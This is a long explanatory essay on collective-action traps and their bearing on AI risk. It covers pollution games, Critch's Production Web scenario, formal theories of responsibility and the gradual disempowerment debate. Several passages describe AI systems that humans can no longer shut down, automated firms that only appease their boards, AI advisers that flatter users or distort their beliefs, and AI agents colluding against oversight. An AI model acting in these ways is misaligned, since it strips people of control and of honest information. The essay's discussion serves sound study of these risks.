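Suppose d of the other nine mills dump. The tenth gets −(d + 1) if it dumps too and −(d + 3) if it filters, so dumping is better by 2, whatever d is. The mill saves 3 on the filter and loses 1 through its own waste. Its waste also costs the other nine mills a total of 9, but that never appears in its accounts. If all ten owners reason this way, they all dump and each gets −10, whereas each would get −3 if they all filtered. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

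The same thing can happen without any reasoning. Suppose nine mills dump and one filters because its owner has a conscience. The dumpers get −9 each and the filterer gets −12. The filterer goes bankrupt, and the mill's buyer stops filtering. Now all ten mills dump and get −10 each, so the other nine are worse off than before. Selection favours whatever does better than its neighbours, even if everybody ends up worse off.

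Choice and selection can even lead to opposite outcomes. If a filter cost only 0.5, any owner who compared the costs would install one, since dumping would save 0.5 and cost the mill 1. But a filtering mill would still earn 0.5 less than a dumping mill on the same river. If new owners copied the richest mill, dumping would spread even though no owner gained by switching to it.

Now suppose, with the filter back at 3, that the river has fish, which die if five or more mills dump.

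| Mills that dump | Each dumper gets | Each filterer gets | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −3 | Live |
| 4 | −4 | −7 | Live |
| 5 | −5 | −8 | Die |
| 9 | −9 | −12 | Die |
| 10 | −10 | – | Die |

When all ten mills dump, a mill that filters alone loses 2 and saves no fish. If six filter together, the fish live and each of the six gets −7, up from −10. So no mill can stop the harm alone, but a group can. Four mills filtering together would also gain, at −9 each, but the fish would still die.

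The six will find it hard to keep their agreement, because any of them could get −5 by going back to dumping. But under the agreement, a mill that did so would be the fifth dumper, so it could no longer say that its choice made no difference to the fish. A fine of more than 2 for dumping would remove the temptation.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made this kind of trap widely known. One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, and a reply on the blog Nintil gives the figures. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes any profit. A filter costs $300 a month, so once all the farms have one, they earn $700 each. Then one farmer disconnects his filter and makes $999 while the others make $699, and they soon copy him.

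Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops, cancer and competition for houses near good schools. People compete for one thing, and somebody finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice do well, and the others have to follow or drop out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, without the thing they sacrificed. Someone with power over all the competitors could order them to stop, but nobody inside the competition has that power.

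Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name "Moloch" to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which took it from a god in the Bible whose worshippers were said to sacrifice children. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it, and answers "Moloch." He does not believe in the demon, but he thinks picturing the system as a person makes it more obvious that no person is running it.

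Some of Alexander's traps work differently from the mills. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. People obey only because they expect others to enforce the rules. Nintil replies that a family would admit over dinner that the system is absurd, agree not to kill each other over it, and then talk to their friends. That could work, because once people stop expecting punishment they have no reason to shock themselves. But if the mill owners made a similar agreement, each would still be 2 better off by dumping.

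Nintil has other replies that do apply to the mills. One is that most real dilemmas recur. Suppose every mill filters as long as all of them filtered last year, and all of them dump forever once any mill dumps. A mill that dumps first gains 2 that year and loses 7 in every later year. Dumping first is then profitable only if the owner values next year's money at less than two ninths of this year's. This gives the mills a good reason to keep filtering, provided they can see who is dumping and expect to stay in business.

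Another reply is that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. On the simplest reading, in which an owner counts the neighbours' losses at 5 per cent of their value, this is too optimistic. The owner would weigh a loss of 0.45 against a gain of 2, and would still dump. To change that decision, the owner would have to count the losses at more than 22 per cent. On the fish farms, 5 per cent of the harm to others comes to about $50 a month, against a saving of $299.

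Mergers work better. Nintil mentions the rivals PayPal and X.com, which merged in 2000 because both feared a crash. A company that owned four of the mills would lose 4 by dumping at one of them and save only 3, so it would filter at all four out of self-interest. If it owned six, its filters would also protect the fish.

### Processes that run whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave a more general account in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whichever participants carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends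 up.

Critch remarks that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member. The same applies to the mills, where an owner loses 2 by filtering alone but gains 7 under a binding agreement that all ten will filter. An owner might therefore refuse to filter alone but welcome the agreement.

The post's main example is a story called the Production Web. Competing technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Firms that don't automate fall behind. The automated firms trade with each other faster than people can follow, and within a few years they replace their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. Regulators cannot work out how the firms operate, and lawyers struggle to show that anybody has been harmed, since competition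 law mostly protects consumers and consumers are doing well. The firms' boards are no longer sure whether the machines are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. Production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until humans die out.

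Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way. Critch explains this by treating competitive pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat does. Firms that produce more slowly lose business to faster ones whether managers or engineers are replaced first, so one could predict the automation without knowing its order.

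Another of the stories is about whether having humans in the loop makes a difference. Two countries each have a system that detects attacks, and each threatens total retaliation. In one version, the system retaliates by itself. In the other, it reports to officers who have public orders to retaliate. A false alarm destroys everyone in both versions. But Critch stipulates that the officers act on the system's reports, and an officer who doubted the alarm might not. The story therefore shows only that a human who just carries out instructions adds no safety, not that supervision is useless.

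Critch declines to call such processes agents, on the grounds that the label would cause more confusion than it is worth. The post includes an informal definition for readers who want to treat them as agents, but Critch advises against using it there. This restraint is useful when deciding who should answer for the harm, because a control loop, like the market itself, does not weigh reasons.

Critch describes the same human extinction in two ways. In one, many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part. In the other, competitive pressure gradually removed people from control and then eliminated them. He considers both descriptions correct, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests ensuring that every company and AI system strongly prefers human survival, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level. He regards both remedies as valuable and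 arguably necessary. He adds that some processes of this kind are good, such as competition among private regulators to find the best ways of controlling AI.

The stories are evidence that such an outcome is conceivable, but not that it is likely. One later commenter, who admired the post, objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to being served by machines. In the mill example, the post assumes that the poorest mill soon closes, but if that mill has savings, loyal customers or a subsidy, the filter may survive for decades.

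### Whether loyal machines would prevent it

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what the people they work for want), doubted that the story could happen if alignment succeeded. He asked why any company would aim to maximise production if the software running it served the shareholders. An automated chief executive that foresaw disaster would explain it to the board, and if food and oxygen became scarce, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. He concluded that Critch had described machines that were not aligned with their owners.

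Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the board has already told the automated executive to act faster than the board can follow, because rival boards have done the same. The executive obeys, making many compromises that the board dislikes but prefers to losing to its competitors. All the boards wish everybody would slow down, but none manages to arrange it. Critch also warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as perfectly aligned, because a process that keeps 99.99 per cent of something at every step has practically none of it left after a million steps.

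The mill example supports Critch's point that managers can be loyal to their owners and still produce a result that all the owners hate. Suppose that each owner hires a perfectly loyal manager. If the other nine mills dump, a manager who wants the best for the owner will dump too, since −10 is better than −12. But loyal managers would also look for an agreement, and an agreement among six of them would be enough to save the fish. The dispute is then about whether they would reach one in time.

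Christiano also argued that the race is much slower than Critch thinks. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human life. He estimated that this group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the loss is nearer a third. In the model's terms, he thinks the filter puts groups that support human life at very little disadvantage. Critch accepted that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but thought that early on, while several powers were racing, small advantages for those who ignored human values would add up.

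Another commenter thought a few governments would step in, since they already regulate companies for far less serious reasons than extinction and have so far avoided a nuclear war. If only a few powers have to agree, the problem is more like finding six mills out of ten than six hundred farms out of a thousand. Critch still personally estimated a 10 per cent or greater chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century. This estimate does not come from a model.

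Christiano's argument is strongest where the harm is sudden, obvious and fatal to the owners. It is weaker for slow losses that fall on people who own no shares. Owners can also lose without noticing, as in one commenter's example of a company that raises its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live. The theory of gradual disempowerment develops the worry that people lose influence in small steps like these.

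### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Critch's stories leave open who would be responsible. Logicians and computer scientists have tried to define responsibility precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Under their usual definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they had a strategy (a plan for all their remaining choices) that would have prevented it whatever everybody else did. This is a strict version of the control condition for blame.

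Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) illustrates the definition with two factories on a river where 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. Both factories dump all the pollutant they have at the same time.

| Factory A has | Factory B has | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither |

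When both could have prevented the deaths, there is a *diffusion of responsibility*, and each can blame the other. When neither could, there is a responsibility gap, which some writers call a void. There is also a gap if all ten mills dump, because the other nine could have killed the fish anyway, so no mill is responsible for the deaths.

Making decisions in sequence can shrink a responsibility gap. If B chooses after A and sees that A has held back, B alone can save the fish and is responsible if B does not. Jiang and Naumov compare this with give-way signs, which settle who has to avoid a collision. But a sequence does not always help. In many American states a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor agree, an example that Jiang and Naumov (2025) discuss in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. Suppose the board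 refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board. By this definition nobody is responsible for the execution, and reversing the order would not help.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied voids in committees that judge an option by several criteria, as the lake council did when it voted separately on whether the stock was falling and whether a limit would help. As Jiang and Naumov explain, Braham and van Hees say a member could have done otherwise if the member failed to take the action that was most effective in preventing the result, which is a more lenient test than requiring a guarantee. They also consider "fragmentation", in which different members are responsible for different aspects of a decision. On the lake council, one member might be responsible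 for the finding about the stock and another for the finding about the limit, with nobody responsible for both. Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure of this kind with neither voids nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines what the group decides.

### Shared decisions and dictators

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved a similar result about diffusion. In their example, the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation, there was no President with a veto, so Congress alone was responsible.

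A dictator, in their sense, is someone who can secure any of the possible results from the start, whatever the others do. They proved two things about decisions that people make in turn, knowing all the earlier choices:

- If two people decide, the only way to avoid diffusion is for one of them to be a dictator.
- If more than two decide, the only way to avoid it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the earlier steps pick one person who can then choose any of the results.

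The full proof is long, but a simple case shows why something like this must be true. In some American colonies, an assembly could reject a bill or pass it on to the English king, who could then approve or veto it, so either could have prevented any bill that became law. This overlap arises whenever an early choice could have ruled out the result that somebody later picks. A procedure avoids this overlap only if the early choices leave every result open, which means they can only settle who will decide. With two people, one of them can always make sure of being the one who decides, and is therefore a dictator from the start.

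Having a dictator does not by itself prevent diffusion of responsibility. Under the Constitution, Congress counts as a dictator because it can reject a bill at the start or override a veto at the end, but the President can still share responsibility for a failed bill.

Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion of responsibility without a dictator. But it does so only because no voter can guarantee the result, so nobody is responsible for it. The theorem does not cover this kind of vote because the voters choose without seeing each other's choices. It also does not cover most markets, because firms rarely know everything their rivals have done.

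The result is also less bleak if only harmful outcomes need somebody to answer for them. If two factories have 10 kilograms each, neither is a dictator, because neither can kill the fish alone, but somebody is responsible whenever the fish die. Giving everyone a veto over the harm closes the responsibility gap but diffuses responsibility among them.

### Being responsible for the gap

In their article on higher-order responsibility, Jiang and Naumov suggest that when nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may be responsible for the fact that nobody is. They give the example of a conference paper that no one reviews. If the organisers assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned it, there is a gap in responsibility, and the chair has *second-order* responsibility for leaving it. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap too,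 and the same question arises at the third order.

They prove that this search always ends. If n people each act once, in a known order, somebody is responsible, at order n or lower, for any harm. When three factories each dump 20 kilograms, the one that chose first has third-order responsibility, because holding back would have guaranteed that somebody was responsible, at the first or second order, for any fish that died.

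The answer is less satisfying for the mills. Suppose they choose one after another and all ten dump. Under the definition, nobody is responsible until the sixth order, where the first five mills all are, because any of them could have delayed the fifth dumping. The last five dumped just as much but are not responsible at any order, because the fish were already doomed when their turn came. Jiang and Naumov recommend higher-order responsibility partly because it picks out individuals, but here it picks out five mills, and it does so because they chose first. People who demand that someone answer for a dead river probably do not have sixth-order responsibility in mind.

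The main alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. When the mills choose at the same time, that means any six of them. There are 210 such groups among the ten mills, and all of them qualify equally. This describes the situation fairly, but it gives an angler no better idea of which mill to complain to.

### Arranging for several people to be responsible

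It may be more useful to change who controls the decisions before any harm occurs. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) imagine three factories and three lakes. Each factory has to dump its waste into one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories use it. If the factories choose at the same time, none is responsible for any deaths, because none can guarantee that all the fish will live. If they choose in turn and one company controls the second and third factories, that company can always keep the three factories' waste in separate lakes, so it is responsible for any deaths. If one company controls the first and second factories instead, fish can still die without anyone being responsible.

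Peer k-oversight is an arrangement in which at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. The main theorem is that if any division of control achieves this, some division among just k agents does too. There is also a method for finding such a division or showing that none exists.

For the mills, the method produces a permit office with five officers. The mills ask in turn for permission to dump. Each officer decides on requests until she grants one, then hands over to the next. The fish die only if all five officers grant a permit, so any of them could have prevented the deaths by refusing every request. Five people are therefore responsible whenever the fish die. The same method shows that no arrangement could raise that number to six.

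Such an office protects the fish as long as one officer is careful, even if the other four take bribes. Mohsen and Naumov, who have AI agents in mind, suggest that oversight by k + 1 agents guards against k that collude. But Naumov and Tao treat this sharing of responsibility as a fault. Five officers who can each stop the harm are a strong safeguard if each acts as if the others will not, but they may be worse than one officer working alone if each relies on the others. The theorems cannot show which will happen, because the definition concerns what people are able to do, not what they are likely to do.

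The method is fast relative to the size of a diagram that shows every possible course of events, but the diagram doubles in size with each further yes-or-no decision. Ten mills have 1,024 possible combinations of choices, and forty fishing families have about a trillion. A formula can describe such a process much more briefly, but Jiang and Naumov showed that no efficient general method exists for checking a formula for gaps or diffusion, unless some standard assumptions in computer science are false. For a real market, nobody could write down the formula. The mill owners would also have to agree to hand their decisions to the permit office.

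### What the definition leaves out

The definition comes from a principle that Harry Frankfurt stated in order to reject it, using the example of Black and Jones. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge in a footnote that it sometimes doesn't match our idea of moral responsibility. One of Jiang and Naumov's examples shows how badly it can fail. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit him and broke his neck. By their definition the uncle is responsible, because he could have avoided the collision by driving on, while the lorry driver is not, because by then he could not have prevented it.

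Most people would blame the lorry driver for following too closely. The model yields the opposite result because it starts at the yellow light, after the driver had chosen his distance. Whoever draws the diagram decides which choices are counted, and a company accused of causing harm has an interest in starting the diagram late.

The demand for a guarantee is also very strict. Suppose exactly five mills dump and the fish die. Any one of the five could have saved the fish by filtering, given what the other mills did. Yet if they all chose at the same time, none counts as responsible, because the other mills might have dumped too. A mill with a 99 per cent chance of saving the fish counts as no more responsible than one with no chance.

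Under a rival definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if their action made it certain, whatever anybody else did. The clemency board is then responsible for the execution, since its refusal was enough to ensure it. This fits ordinary judgement better in that case, and Mohsen and Naumov state that their results also hold for a notion that combines the two definitions. But none of the ten mills is responsible under the rival definition either, because no single mill's waste is enough to kill the fish.

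Both definitions omit the knowledge condition, so a factory that doesn't know its waste is poisonous is as responsible as one that does. They also ignore what prevention would have cost, so an owner who could have saved the fish for a small fee is as responsible as one who would have gone bankrupt. Finally, they take everybody's powers as given. In Critch's story, no single board could have guaranteed human survival, so none is responsible by the strict definition. But each board chose to stop checking what its own software did, and we can ask it to justify that choice even if its rivals had already made it.

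## The theory that institutions serve people because they depend on them

In Critch's Production Web, firms could neglect the public once they no longer needed human workers. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, develops a general theory of this kind of loss. It argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.

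The second reason, dependence, applies even where nobody means well. A factory owner who despises his workers still has to pay them enough to come back the next day. If AI could do nearly all the work more cheaply, he would no longer have to, and Kulveit and colleagues think that people's votes and purchases would then lose much of their influence too. They expect people to lose influence gradually, without a machine uprising, until it cannot be regained.

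*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. People delegate decisions all the time, and doing so does not always meet this definition. A town that lets software run its buses, for example, falls far short of it as long as the council can cancel the contract.

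### From wages to what the economy makes

The economic part of the argument has five steps:

1. Firms need workers, so they pay wages.
2. Households spend most of what they earn. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending near 70 per cent of GDP in the United States.
3. Firms profit by making what households buy, so land, energy and machinery go into food, homes and medicine.
4. Once AI can do a job for less, a firm that keeps its human staff has higher costs than its rivals and loses business to them.
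5. As more firms automate, wages buy a smaller share of what the economy makes, and production shifts towards other buyers.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose that workers spend all their wages, while owners spend a quarter of their income and reinvest the rest. Suppose automation then doubles output but cuts wages by two thirds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
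| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 180 |
| Spending by all households | 70 | 65 |
| Reinvestment | 30 | 135 |
| Share of output that wages buy | 60% | 10% |

A builder who used to put up flats now earns more from data centres, which compete with workers for land and electricity. The builder has nothing against the workers and is still building what customers order.

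The owners in this example are people too, and their income has more than quadrupled. By itself, the economic argument shows how most people could lose influence to a few. Kulveit and colleagues also need their arguments about the state and culture to reach the stronger conclusion that humans in general could lose control.

### The state and culture

A government funded by taxes on wages loses money when its people are sick, idle or in revolt. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

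Elections could in principle continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws, and would come to see slow human decisions as a weakness. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises the result as an effective state without working mechanisms of democratic participation.

Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop eating or working would soon die out, so the ideas that lasted were mostly ones that left people alive and productive. If AI systems did the work and wrote most of the books, songs and arguments, a movement could flourish while its human followers did badly.

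At present, each of these systems can help repair the others. Voters can demand a minimum wage when employers pay too little, and writers can turn the public against an oppressive government. But damage to one system can also spread to the others. People without wages have less money for political campaigns. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has reason not to offend them, and it is unlikely to restrict the use of AI if the public has come to admire handing decisions to machines.

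No step requires ill will from a person or a machine. An employer cuts costs, an official shortens a queue and a viewer picks the more entertaining video. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this route to disaster as unintentional and caused by many agents. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that the disaster could happen even if every AI faithfully pursued its operators' goals.

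### Evidence from oil states and kings

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the history of rentier states, which rely on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI systems by the amount of text they process. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and give their citizens free schooling and health care. Saudis and Omanis cannot vote their rulers out, however, so these two countries suggest that people whose taxes a government does not need may have little say and still live comfortably.

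Nusrat Molla, who has built a mathematical model of the "resource curse", told Princeton University that there is strong evidence that resource revenues affect how accountable institutions are. Much of the research on the curse is about economic growth instead. Frankel (2026), in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, defines it as the harm that a booming commodity sector can do to a country's growth, whereas an automated economy might grow very fast. According to *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps* (2026), it remains hard to say when and why the wider curse occurs, or whether a community can escape it.

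Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy with generous public services. The usual explanation is that it had strong institutions before it found the oil. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that compares AI to oil, objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for comparing them to prove this.

The comparison could mislead in either direction. Oil often enriched rulers who had never faced a strong parliament, while much of the income from AI will go to established democracies, which look more like Norway. On the other hand, oil states can do without taxpayers, but even the richest needs loyal police, soldiers, officials and engineers. No government has yet been able to do without these people as well, so oil states are not evidence of how such a government would behave.

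Kulveit also gives the example of the British monarchy. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a real say in how the money was used. It still collects in the king's name, but he has no control over it. People might likewise own an income on paper but have no say in how it is used. A commenter replied that kings did not lose power quietly: Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example supports the claim that formal power can become empty, but not that this happens unnoticed.

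### Whether everyone would lose control

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks the theory explains how most people might lose influence but not how everybody would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he guesses that if developers can reliably align AI, a loss of control by all humans is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He gives several reasons:

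- Humans own the capital, so when wages disappear, the income goes to human owners.
- If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers would push their pay down towards their running costs, and governments could tax the rest.
- People with money would still decide which films, news and advice to pay for.
- The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would want to keep their power, and could get honest advice from AI on how to do it.

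The invented economy above supports the first point, since the owners' income rises from 40 to 180. Kulveit replies that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another reply is that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, and without wages everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Kulveit also argues that money does not protect culture, because culture shapes what people want to buy. He mentions anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence political argument in the United States, although the people behind them have very little money. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, but that does not help much if the owners are competing for clicks.

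Taxing AI may also be harder than Davidson suggests. In the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), ordinary corporation tax and a robot tax both miss nearly all of the lasting surplus, which goes to AI's owners as rent. A levy on AI revenue does reach that surplus, although the revenue shrinks once the government taxes it. Even a successful levy would make the government depend on AI for its revenue, as Saudi Arabia's government depends on oil. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass such taxes early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Davidson suggests giving everyone capital and letting them draw only the interest, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new decision every year. However, a government that no longer needed its citizens could still take the capital back.

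*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a new legal form for AI agents, is more confident about politics. It argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners offer some support for this view. Few employers need their labour, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But workers also have reasons to support this spending, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so the example does not show how a government would treat a population in which hardly anyone worked.

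Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. In his view, people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and keeping them in charge could be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Kulveit asks whom the AI would serve. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be a dictatorship. Davidson is concerned with how good the decisions are, and Kulveit with who could change course if they turned out badly. A country could have both good decisions and the power to change course if it could take back what it had delegated. That would depend on competition and on whether anyone still knew how to do the work.

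Davidson tried to make the best case for the theory himself. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who want the truth become a shrinking minority, and the rest adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large changes were unlikely. He also thinks most of the work on the problem can wait, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond. That is true only as long as the people who notice the change can still reverse it.

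### Whether loyal advisers would give warning

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that self-interest would prevent the outcome if AI could be made loyal to particular people. A minister or shareholder would ask a loyal AI adviser how a proposed change would affect them, and would oppose it if told it would leave them powerless. He doubts that powerful people would fail to ask.

Kulveit replied that presidents and chief executives already spend much of their time serving the institutions they nominally direct, often without realising it. He also doubted that any developer was seriously trying to make AI loyal to one individual. In his parody, a well-behaved adviser confirms that its user is losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then says it cannot help destabilise the government and offers mental health advice instead.

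Greenblatt himself acknowledges that advice may not be enough for problems that people can only solve by acting together. This is a large exception. A loyal adviser could have told each family on the lake that the fishery was heading for collapse, but each would still have gained by buying the net.

Another participant in the debate proposed a model of such a race, in which two teams of humans and AI compete and the more powerful team survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The first team wins, and no humans are left in control.

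Greenblatt changed the model to two companies, one of which wants its humans to keep control. Its lead over the other is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three. If alignment is already solved, its AI can compete just as hard and still defer to the humans on how to use what it wins, so the company has almost a 50 per cent chance. If alignment is not solved, the company spends a month on the problem and has an even chance of succeeding. It then wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead:

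chance of winning with humans in control = 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is a third of the original chance, but Greenblatt would call the loss a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment. Nobody has measured the cost of keeping humans in control, which Greenblatt thinks is mostly a one-time cost and his opponents think recurs. If it recurs, even a small cost adds up, as Critch argued against Christiano.

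Greenblatt also argues that keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of the world's GDP. Another commenter answered that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would cost closer to all of today's GDP, though a much larger economy could afford it more easily. Greenblatt agreed that the typical person should not find his argument reassuring. It is meant to show that some humans would keep control, and people without power could do little in response to a warning.

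### Whether institutions served people before AI

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences, though they add in a footnote that this does not mean just or ethical. A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, argues that this is too generous, at least for the United States. It cites a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002, which found that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. The essay also reports that the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. People who already struggle to understand and correct their institutions will have less chance of stopping AI from displacing them.

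The essay presents this as a change to the theory's starting point, but the evidence from Gilens and Page also raises doubt about whether dependence makes institutions serve people. Employers and the government needed American workers throughout those years, and the majority still tended to lose such disagreements. Slavery is a much stronger example, because plantation owners could not do without enslaved workers and responded with violence, not better treatment. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate, which usually means being free to leave, organise and strike. A defender of the theory can accept this and say that dependence is one of several conditions, but then its loss matters most in countries where workers have these freedoms, and less where they never had them.

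### Work from 2026 that extends or tests the theory

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds the loss of skill to this process. Institutions hand work to AI because people are slower. People then lose the ability to do the work, which makes resistance harder. Ordinary institutional incentives are enough to cause this. A tax office that dismisses its last experienced inspectors may save money for years before anyone needs to check the software's work by hand.

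Jedlička mainly objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also react through protest, political movements and open conflict, often before the expected change arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and belief in a coming loss of control could likewise set off a struggle long before any such loss. Jedlička expects AI's future to branch, reverse or change suddenly, and offers historical parallels as illustrations, not as proof. His criticism makes a steady loss of human power less plausible. It does not show that resistance would succeed, and automation would weaken strikes, one of its traditional methods.

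Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper, helped look for early signs in actual use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, take over their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

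Conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind received more approval from users than average. A company that trains its models on users' approval could therefore strengthen the tendency without intending to. Among conversations with user feedback, the problem appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed.

Sharma and colleagues connect this to the larger theory through competition. Teams of humans and AI may outperform people working alone, and if the AI distorts what its partners value, more and more of the important work will reflect values that nobody really holds. The study does not test whether institutions neglect people they no longer need. A closer test would track how governments treat their citizens as the share of revenue from wages falls, and compare them with similar governments where that share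 does not fall.

### Participation as a brake

If the theory is right, people who supply labour or demand can restrain a process that they neither direct nor understand. Workers can stop a mill by striking, whether its owner is cruel or only keeping up with the competition, and they don't have to find out who is to blame first. An owner who replaces them with machines takes away this power, even if he compensates them so generously that they are no poorer.

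An institution's dependence on people is also a different safeguard from having a person approve individual decisions. A loan officer who checks the software's output can stop a bad loan but has no leverage over a bank that can replace the officer tomorrow.

The inefficacy problem makes it hard to blame any one owner when people lose their power to stop a harmful process. Here too, those who can change the rules are better candidates for a duty to act. A legislature could give people other ways to stop such a process, such as enforceable rights over public AI systems or a share in their ownership. Kulveit and colleagues, among others, have published warnings, so legislators could not easily claim later that nobody had foreseen the result.

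Jobs matter to this argument because they let people refuse. Some other enforceable power to refuse could take their place, so the argument doesn't oblige people to keep doing jobs that machines could do better. People could win such a power much more easily while a general strike could still bring the country to a halt.

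## Laboratory experiments on people who cause harm together

People's power to refuse can restrain a harmful process only if they use it. To study when people refuse, economists and psychologists have offered volunteers money to cause a small but real harm, or to let one happen. Some volunteers decide alone, while others bargain, compete, decide in groups or instruct a machine. If researchers assign volunteers to these situations at random, and those in one situation behave differently from those in another, the situation is the likely reason.

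### Mice and markets

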